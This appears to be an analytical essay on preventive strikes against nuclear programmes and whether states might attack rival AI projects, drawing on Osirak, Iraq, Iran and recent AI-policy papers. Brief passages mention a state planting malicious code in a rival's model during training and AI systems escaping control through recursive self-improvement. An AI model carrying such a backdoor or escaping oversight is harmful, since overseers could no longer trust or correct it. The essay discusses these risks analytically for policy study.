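On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iranian jets had bombed it the previous September, with little effect. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs and another Holocaust would have followed. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Israel said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The Modern War Institute at West Point concludes that the raid achieved Israel's stated aim of getting rid of the reactor.

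The attack on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, according to *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources. It also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The reactor was not meant to make plutonium for weapons, according to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same scholar. Iraq wanted it for the know-how it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor free from inspection. Begin was therefore wrong about Osirak's purpose, though he had reason to suspect that Iraq might eventually seek a bomb.

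*The Osiraq Myth*, a 2004 brief by the political scientist Dan Reiter cited in a post on The Duck of Minerva, disputes the claim, often made by the raid's supporters, that it ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions for good. The 1991 war with the United States, which Iraq brought on itself by invading Kuwait, interrupted Iraq's secret nuclear programme. This weakens the supporters' best argument, which is that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought that war. If Saddam had waited a few years to invade, the raid might now be the standard example of a preventive strike that led a country to build the bomb.

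Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with only the beginnings of a programme may decide that rebuilding costs too much. In the middle stages the results are mixed, because an attack makes the bomb both harder to get and more attractive. A state that has already mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly, and may decide after an attack to finish a bomb. Syria seems to fit the early stage. After Israel bombed its unfinished reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another.

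### Iraq in 2003

By 2003 the American government was again afraid of Iraqi weapons. In October 2002 its intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which could probably produce a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the approaching invasion forced them to leave.

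The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found only old and degraded munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam had contributed to the error by never giving a full account of what he had destroyed, because he wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons.

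The Iraq War comes closest to the kind of catastrophe that people fear over AI, because it was fought over weapons that did not exist. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence before American troops left in 2011. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers also died. No bargain could have removed the danger the invaders described, because Iraq had no such weapons left to give up.

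Braut-Hegghammer, in a commentary on Iran, writes that between 1991 and 2003 air strikes on Iraq were largely ineffectual, containment broke down and regime change proved disastrous. The Iraq Survey Group's findings support a more favorable view of containment. International support for sanctions was weakening, but Iraq had disarmed. US officials could not see this and took the absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

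### Iran since June 2025

There was much less doubt about what Iran could build. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had measured most of its uranium. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%. By the agency's usual measure, Iran had enough for roughly ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

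The argument was about whether Iran intended to build a nuclear bomb. American agencies had assessed that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered one. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, Israel concluded that Iran would rush to build one because its network of allied militias was falling apart. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told senators that the absence of an order meant little when Iran had enriched so much uranium so fast, and compared Iran to a football team that had already marched 99 yards.

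Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at only a few months. In May 2026 the White House still maintained that the strikes had "obliterated" the facilities, according to JNS (2026). CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes intelligence assessments in Washington and Jerusalem as much more fragmented than the public statements of the two countries' leaders.

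The most useful figures are estimates of how long Iran would need to make a bomb. Before the strikes, American agencies estimated three to six months, and afterwards nine months to a year, according to officials quoted in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. But the time needed is counted from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so the strikes delayed nothing if Khamenei never intended to order one.

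The strikes also ended most outside knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The IAEA can no longer account for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. It also does not know the precise location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began.

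On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By the time a ceasefire began on 7 April, Iran had choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, according to Jordan News' *Limited Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program According to U.S. Intelligence Assessment*. The United States and Israel mostly targeted Iran's conventional forces. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that the war had not changed the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb. Either Iran had not moved closer to a bomb in the ten months since the first strikes, or US intelligence agencies could not see that it had.

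The uncertainty has grown since. In June 2026 Iran let inspectors into its power plant at Bushehr, which the 2025 strikes had not damaged. By 13 November it had still not let them back into any of the bombed facilities, and the IAEA told its members it was "increasingly concerned" about the missing plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The same day, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal and that Iranian officials refused to send their uranium abroad. Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

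Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis implies that the strikes may have brought an Iranian bomb closer, because Iran had mastered uranium enrichment long before them. There is no public evidence yet that Iran has decided to build one. Her warning about the loss of information has already come true. In early June 2025 the world knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and where most of it was. A government deciding whether to attack a third time now has much less information.

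### How often states strike

These cases are famous because they are unusual. Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter thinks governments often hold back because looking like the aggressor would hurt them politically. In October 1973, Israel's leaders learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack, but chose not to strike first, partly because they feared losing American support.

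Reiter counted three preemptive wars out of 67, or under 5%, but one of the three, World War I, killed millions of people. Whether it belongs on the list is debatable, because Fearon doubts how much the fear of being struck first mattered in 1914. Reiter's count is weak evidence about preventive war, which has a looser definition. It also can't be used to estimate how often a crisis with preemptive pressures ends in war, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully.

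In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that had no nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of states, year by year, to see what distinguished these cases from the far more numerous years in which nobody considered an attack. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

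Fuhrmann's later survey lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities, mostly during wars that had begun for other reasons. Braut-Hegghammer's stricter 2011 count includes only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Osirak and al-Kibar. Fuhrmann also describes plans for attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped.

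| Would-be attacker | Target | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's Dimona plant | 1967 | Israel attacked Egypt first |
| Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear facilities | 1969 | Moscow held back |
| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | 1982–87 | India approved one raid, then cancelled it at the last minute |
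| United States | North Korean nuclear sites | 1994 | The two countries reached a deal |

Even this longer list is a biased sample. Historians know about the American plans of 1963 because the government declassified its files, and other governments may have considered attacks that nobody will hear of. States also choose targets they think they can destroy. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one vital facility, so Israel's success there is a poor guide to what would happen against a state with twenty. The list also omits programmes that states never started because they expected an attack, which would count as successes for the threat of force.

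There are too few cases to correct for any of this. Even if all three attacks on Braut-Hegghammer's list had worked, that would be weak evidence, because a method that succeeds half the time produces three successes in a row one time in eight. Fuhrmann and Kreps can show fairly convincingly which states attract attacks, but judging whether the attacks work requires case studies. Osirak shows that those judgments can change greatly when the target's archives open.

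Leaders feared condemnation in several of these cases. Indian officials worried about it over Kahuta, and President Bush expected "severe blowback" when Israel asked him to bomb al-Kibar. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to imminent attacks, using a test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Under this test, the need to act must be immediate and overwhelming, with no alternative and no time to deliberate. A weapon that a rival might finish in a few years does not meet it, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid even though Israel pleaded self-defence. IAEA General Conference resolutions treat any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the Charter, and Article 56 of a 1977 protocol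 to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection in war. However, enforcement is weak, and few leaders criticised the bombing of al-Kibar.

### What carries over to AI projects

The United States and China, the most likely opponents in a conflict over AI, both have nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's survey, no attack damaged the nuclear facilities of a state that already had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed. The completed raids hit countries that could retaliate far less than the United States or China could. The more relevant precedents are therefore probably the American debate over attacking the Soviet Union and the Soviet threats against China in 1969, neither of which led to an attack.

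Large AI data centres are easy to find because they need enormous buildings and power supplies, but it is much harder to tell what they are doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. American analysts could photograph Baotou and still mistake a fuel plant for a reactor. A building full of chips gives even fewer clues, because the same machines could be training a military system or answering customers' questions. No international inspectorate checks what runs on them, so a government considering an attack on an AI project would know about as little about its target as outsiders now know about Iran's uranium.

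Rebuilding could be faster too. A company with many data centres could move its work if one were destroyed, and it could store copies of a trained model in several countries, which Iran cannot do with its enriched uranium. Other parts of an AI programme are harder to replace. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the limits on the race, including the number of advanced chip factories, the machines that equip them, the supply of electricity, and a pool of elite engineers that he puts in the hundreds. An attacker who wanted a long delay would therefore have reason to target factories, power stations or people. Earlier covert campaigns targeted Iraqi and Iranian nuclear scientists. The Osirak strike suggests that destroying equipment does little lasting damage to a programme if its people remain and have a stronger motive to continue.

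The targets in these cases were almost always state programmes, so they offer no close parallel to an attack on privately owned AI companies. Ferguson counts about five companies in the AI race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. Their data centres also serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers, so an attack could harm people in countries that have no part in the dispute. A government may not be able to promise restraint on behalf of a company it does not control. Companies are also much less secretive than Mao's China, which did not publicise its nuclear programme, though a nervous rival would have to decide how much of what they say to believe.

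Robert Johnson thought that a delay of even four or five years did not justify the risks of attacking China. If two AI projects are only months apart, though, a delay like the one the strikes imposed on Iran could decide which finishes first, and that makes an attack more tempting. But a fast-moving project also leaves less time to find out whether the fear is justified. Kennedy was pressing for action by January 1963, and his successor decided against it in September 1964. In those twenty months, Robert Johnson wrote the studies that made the case for restraint, and Khrushchev turned down a joint attack. An AI project could go from rumour to finished system in less than twenty months.

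## What leaders would have to believe before attacking an AI project

A leader who ordered an attack on a rival's AI project would have to accept five claims, or at least think each a good enough bet:

1. The rival will soon have AGI.
2. AGI will give the rival a decisive and lasting advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons.
3. The rival would use that advantage, and cannot credibly promise otherwise.
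4. An attack would delay the project long enough to matter.
5. Retaliation would cost less than waiting.

A leader who firmly rejects any one of these beliefs has no reason to attack. For instance, he might expect AGI next year but decide not to attack the data centres because he thinks his submarines will keep his country safe however capable the AI is.

### Whether a rival will soon have AGI

Forecasts of AGI differ by years. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, several years before Karl Mueller expects AGI. A government considering an attack would care less about the date than about who will reach AGI first, and by how much.

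American companies are currently ahead by a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models that American companies sell to the public. Kimi is the strongest of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Both figures compare only released models. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and a rival government has to guess how good those are.

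It is hard to guess how far a rival's AI project has progressed. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects this to get harder as developers keep their best models internal for longer, though a few spies in the right laboratory would make up for much of the difficulty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, is more pessimistic and finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

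One of Delaney's readers thought most governments would see even AI approaching superintelligence as a harmless commercial product. Its military uses would spread gradually, as those of computers did, and nobody would react as they did to the atomic bomb. If that is right, leaders may never face the decision that the argument for attack assumes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that if AI improves too suddenly, the state that is behind will not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the leading state will never get far enough ahead to be frightening. He thinks a transition lasting months or years would leave time to notice and act.

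### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would probably be decisive militarily, even against nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner compared such a lead to the advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He wrote that better sensors might find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, that vast numbers of tiny drones might slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and that missile defences might become far better.

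James Fearon's 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues cites Aschenbrenner's essays as an example of the view he opposes. He argues that debate is pointless if one side can credit AGI with any power that physics allows. The only sensible policy would then be to destroy all AI work everywhere, and racing to get such powers first would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Fearon instead considers what AGI could not do. If a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, no machine can know the route before the order goes out. AGI also could not predict whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because that would depend on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

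A disarming first strike would run into the same limits. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation it could never rehearse. If, for example, an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, they would all work only 37% of the time. A real attacker could improve on that by aiming several weapons at each target. But Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chances of success, because there would be no test data. He also draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the readings from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

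The defender could also cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a successful first strike, since missiles can now change course unpredictably in flight. A frightened state might also hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's cities, using the same routes that smugglers use to bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries. Fearon can think of little short of mass mind control that would reliably stop all of this.

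If he is right, even a richer America with AGI could not safely invade North Korea. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons already make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is losing.

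Fearon has the stronger argument. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying everything, so a defender only has to leave room for doubt, and Aschenbrenner suggests possible weapons without showing that they would work together on one night. Fearon's case is weakest on timing. A threatened state would still have to build many of the countermeasures he describes, and he accepts that its speed would depend on its politics and bureaucracy. He expects factories and armies to be slow to turn AGI's ideas into working weapons, which would give the defender time. Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up the factories too, and no one has evidence that settles the disagreement.

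Few people have estimated the chance that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and their estimates differ. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts it above 50%. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that it was below 10%.

Fear of a first strike could do harm even if nuclear deterrence holds. Mueller and Brundage's warning about a state that fears losing its deterrent applies even if the fear is unjustified, and Fearon partly agrees. He guesses that few leaders would deliberately attempt a first strike, even if AGI had improved their odds. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other might strike first. He proposes strengthening second-strike forces early, but notes that the resulting arms race could also be dangerous.

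An advantage from AGI would also have to last. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that AGI would not produce geopolitical dominance by itself. The state that had it would need to find tasks that AGI did well and more cheaply than the alternatives, and its attempts to turn AGI into power would sometimes fail. A rival three months behind might have its own AGI before the first state had rebuilt much of its army. For the gap to matter, it would have to widen quickly. Delaney thinks it could, if the first project to automate AI research used the results to extend its lead, but he also thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI remains nearly as good as America's.

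### What a dominant rival would do

Leaders' fear of a rival's AGI depends on what they think the rival would do with it. The bargaining model explains why a rival's promise of restraint would be hard to believe. Delaney applies this point to China. He expects China to take large risks to protect its sovereignty because the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests.

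Delaney also gives reasons why the fear could be exaggerated. A state certain to win a confrontation might still decide that it would lose too much. The United States could lose a few cities if even part of China's arsenal survived, and it would lose trade and divert resources from an economy that might be growing explosively. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which guarantees success, from an overwhelming one, which a state would need to crush a rival with almost no losses.

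A country might also build a promise into the technology. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would want to bind itself so tightly. But an imperfect promise can still be useful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a rival may stay below the threshold for war if it merely becomes more confident that nobody will dominate it.

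The United States and China have little trust in each other over AI. A commentary published by China-US Focus describes a "trust deficit" in which Americans treat Chinese AI as a strategic challenge, while many in China believe that American talk of AI security hides a plan to contain China. People who believe this already have reason to distrust an American promise, whatever they think about superintelligence.

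### How much delay an attack would buy

Analysts disagree about how easy AI projects are to destroy, partly because they have different targets in mind. CNAS (2025), in a report on the world's computing power, said the route to more capable AI runs through specialised chips in massive data centres. Delaney calls this computing power very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* counters that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

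A saboteur who knew which few sites were training a company's largest model could interrupt the work. Stopping the company from resuming it elsewhere would require attacking every site that could host it, which would mean full-scale war. Even the smaller attack would be difficult if the company used hardened underground sites or trained one model across many distant buildings.

The delay an attacker needs depends on how far behind it is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. A Chinese attack that sets them back six months makes the two countries level only if the United States does not retaliate against Chinese data centres, which it very probably would. If the attack sets them back only two months, the Americans are still four months ahead and extremely angry at China. The 2025 strikes on Iran delayed its nuclear programme by only months, even though that programme had far fewer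 sites than either country's AI industry.

If the United States bombed China's data centres while China was behind in AI, it would only lengthen its existing lead. An American president would have a reason to attack only if intelligence suggested that China was about to pull ahead, perhaps through a secret project, and that kind of evidence would be the hardest to check.

An attack could also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans would then hesitate to trust the model with the military tasks that would have to provide a decisive advantage. Making a false claim would take almost no effort, but American engineers would eventually learn to discount such claims.

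### Whether retaliation would cost less than waiting

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival will come to dominate the world, and that an attack would remove a quarter of that risk. The attack would then lower the chance of domination by 10 percentage points. If the leader thinks nuclear war is as bad as domination, the attack is worth making only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 10%. If nuclear war is three times as bad, the limit falls to about 3%. A leader persuaded by Fearon might put the chance of domination at 4% instead of 40%, which would lower the limits to 1% and about 0.3%. These figures leave out every harm short of nuclear war, including the fighting and the loss of trade, so the real limits would be lower.

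Delaney expects fear of escalation to hold China back. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. AI data centres are also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so the victim may treat an attack on them as a bigger step than the attacker intended. Governments already tolerate much hacking, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI companies would be unprecedented. He adds that accepted ideas about strategy can change quickly, and that a war over Taiwan would make such strikes seem less outlandish.

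How much a country loses by waiting depends on its alternatives. China might avoid falling far behind by copying American advances or stealing a finished model, though its shortage of chips might prevent it from making full use of a stolen model. Delaney notes that Russia, which has no real prospect of competing in AI, may have more reason to attack than China does. Most discussion of an attack concerns the United States and China, which may be too narrow a focus.

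Waiting also looks better to leaders who think AGI is dangerous for everybody. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence, that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, are reasons to avoid one. If both hold, racing raises the risk of a great-power war and makes losing control of the technology more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper that models the contest as a series of games, finds that adding shared dangers to the model, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

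### How likely analysts think an attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have made the fullest assessment. They released a working paper in May 2025, and RAND later published their work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They examine what would happen politically if rapid progress continued, and leave aside whether engineers can build AGI.

Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes from the RAND version in *Import AI 430*, has four variables. The first is the nature of the expected shift in power, such as its size and speed. The second and third are how well different kinds of preventive attack would work and what each would cost. The fourth is how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, where "conflict" includes the rival using its new strength to make excessive demands without fighting.

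Burdette and Demelash then worked through three scenarios for how these pressures might produce an attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption lowers the probability, because a state that is behind will think it can catch up. They thought leaders might risk an attack if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and believed they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war.

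Their other finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state's knowledge may explain this as much as its strength does. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether it is possible or what it can do, and it may be better at finding a rival's project. But the finding compares two unlikely events, so it doesn't support the view that a monopolist would probably attack.

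A war to preserve an AGI monopoly would only partly count as an anticipation-driven catastrophe. The attacker would start the war because it expected a rival to build AGI, but it would already have AGI itself and might use it in the fighting.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making an attack harder, and therefore less tempting, by building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant. Progress would then not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, concludes from their work that teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. He treats this as a real objection to informing them, but doesn't think it justifies withholding the information.

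Delaney is more worried. Writing *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* raised his estimate of the chance that AI will cause a war. His later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives probabilities for three steps in a scenario where the United States leads in AI and China might attack.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
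| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The 25% is Delaney's estimate of the chance that Chinese threats and attacks will slow AI down by six months or more and that Washington will give way, not the chance of war. The danger is that Washington does not give way. Multiplying his first two figures gives a 42% chance that Chinese attacks cause a serious delay. If the United States then refuses to back down 40% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that China has done major damage and the Americans press on. Some of those cases would end in war and others in more sabotage.

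These figures conflict less with Burdette and Demelash than they seem to, because Delaney counts hacking and covert sabotage as attacks and thinks they are much likelier than missile strikes. A Chinese cyberattack that quietly ruined an American training run could satisfy his second step, though almost nobody would call it a war. But the two assessments differ on how afraid China is. Delaney's 70% is high for a belief that many Chinese officials may not hold. If the first figure were 30%, the total would fall to about 11%. He also multiplies the steps as if they were largely independent, while acknowledging that China's decision would depend on how it expected Washington to respond.

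### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Stokes, in the CNAS report, considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is "not the North Star" for Chinese AI developers the way it is in Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never be. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

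This evidence is about an industry and a policy community, but a very small number of people would decide whether to attack, and their private views on superintelligence are much harder to discover. China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI with President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, and the two instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But a government can want such talks because it fears superintelligence or because it is worried about hackers and jobs.

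If Chinese leaders are sceptical about AGI, they are less likely to attack over it in the near future, as Rendall and colleagues suggest of policymakers in general. But they could lose that scepticism suddenly. Delaney worries that China might be working on other approaches when the American one succeeds, and so be caught by surprise. Leaders who changed their minds in a week, after a single alarming briefing, would not have studied their options or negotiated, as they might have if they had followed the subject for years. Delaney expects Chinese awareness of AGI to grow a great deal in the coming years, so any restraint that comes from scepticism is probably temporary.

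### How Americans reasoned in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND crisis exercise called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the US National Security Advisor, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. The scenario opened with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

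The participants had trouble judging the first beliefs in the chain, that China's 12-month timetable was realistic and that the American company was telling the truth. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They also argued about exactly how the country would suffer if China developed advanced AI first.

Participants' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first state to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who thought it would were readier to consider steps that would help American AI, even if they reduced stability between the United States and China. They also favoured a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's progress, while those who put safety first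 were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The game is better evidence of how the beliefs connect than of how often a real president would use force, since it was run only six times and participants did not have to live with the result. Participants received the same reports but drew opposite conclusions, depending on what they believed about first-mover advantage, which the reports could not confirm. They also bypassed procedures, which is worrying because the American debate over China's bomb depended heavily on slow ones.

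### The report about Chinese data centres

CNAS published Stokes's report on 27 August 2026. Within about a week, readers around the world were learning that an American think tank wanted to bomb China's data centres.

The CNAS report assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face in four phases: while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to develop it, when only one has it, and when both do. It ends with nine recommendations, none of which is to attack anything. Three of them are for the United States to hold a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to make sure that AGI is on the agenda in diplomatic channels with China.

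Stokes did discuss force, though. In the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as saying that a state that was behind might sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that conventional weapons could destroy data centres. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event, he went further than the written recommendation and said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

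The headlines had some basis, because an exercise on when to intervene would be pointless if it excluded force from the start. But much of the coverage failed to distinguish planning for a decision from recommending one. Wilkins summed up the idea as bombing the data centres "to smithereens", and wrote that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable, although Stokes had explicitly declined to judge whether or when it would arrive. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, described the report as suggesting strikes and added that critics widely considered this reckless.

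The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) said in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that the think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and called the idea reckless in the extreme. It objected that the Americans were using a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and were pushing a technological competition towards a hot war.

The exercise would still be useful, because American officials would probably discover, as Robert Johnson did, that they did not know all the targets and could not say what would happen the day after. But a public exercise could also convince Chinese officials that the United States was preparing to attack, and give them a reason to disperse their data centres, hide their most advanced work or plan a strike of their own. American intelligence analysts would then see more secrecy and military preparation around Chinese AI,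 and might reasonably conclude that China had something to hide.

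## Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes keeping the peace through open threats to sabotage AI projects, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies.

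### Why a rival would sabotage the leader

If the United States were close to building superintelligence, China would have reason to stop the project even if it trusted American intentions. If the Americans lost control of the system, it might destroy China along with everybody else. If they kept control, they might be able to dominate China as completely as the Conquistadors dominated the Aztecs, a comparison Hendrycks and colleagues use. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that America's allies would also have reason to worry about a loss of control.

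*Superintelligence Strategy* aims mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. The possibility of a recursion is also its answer to the objection that the United States and China are only months apart. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but if a recursion packed ten years of research into one, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

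Hendrycks and Khoja think states can act on this fear. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but would lose time and money it needs for the race.

### From spying to strikes

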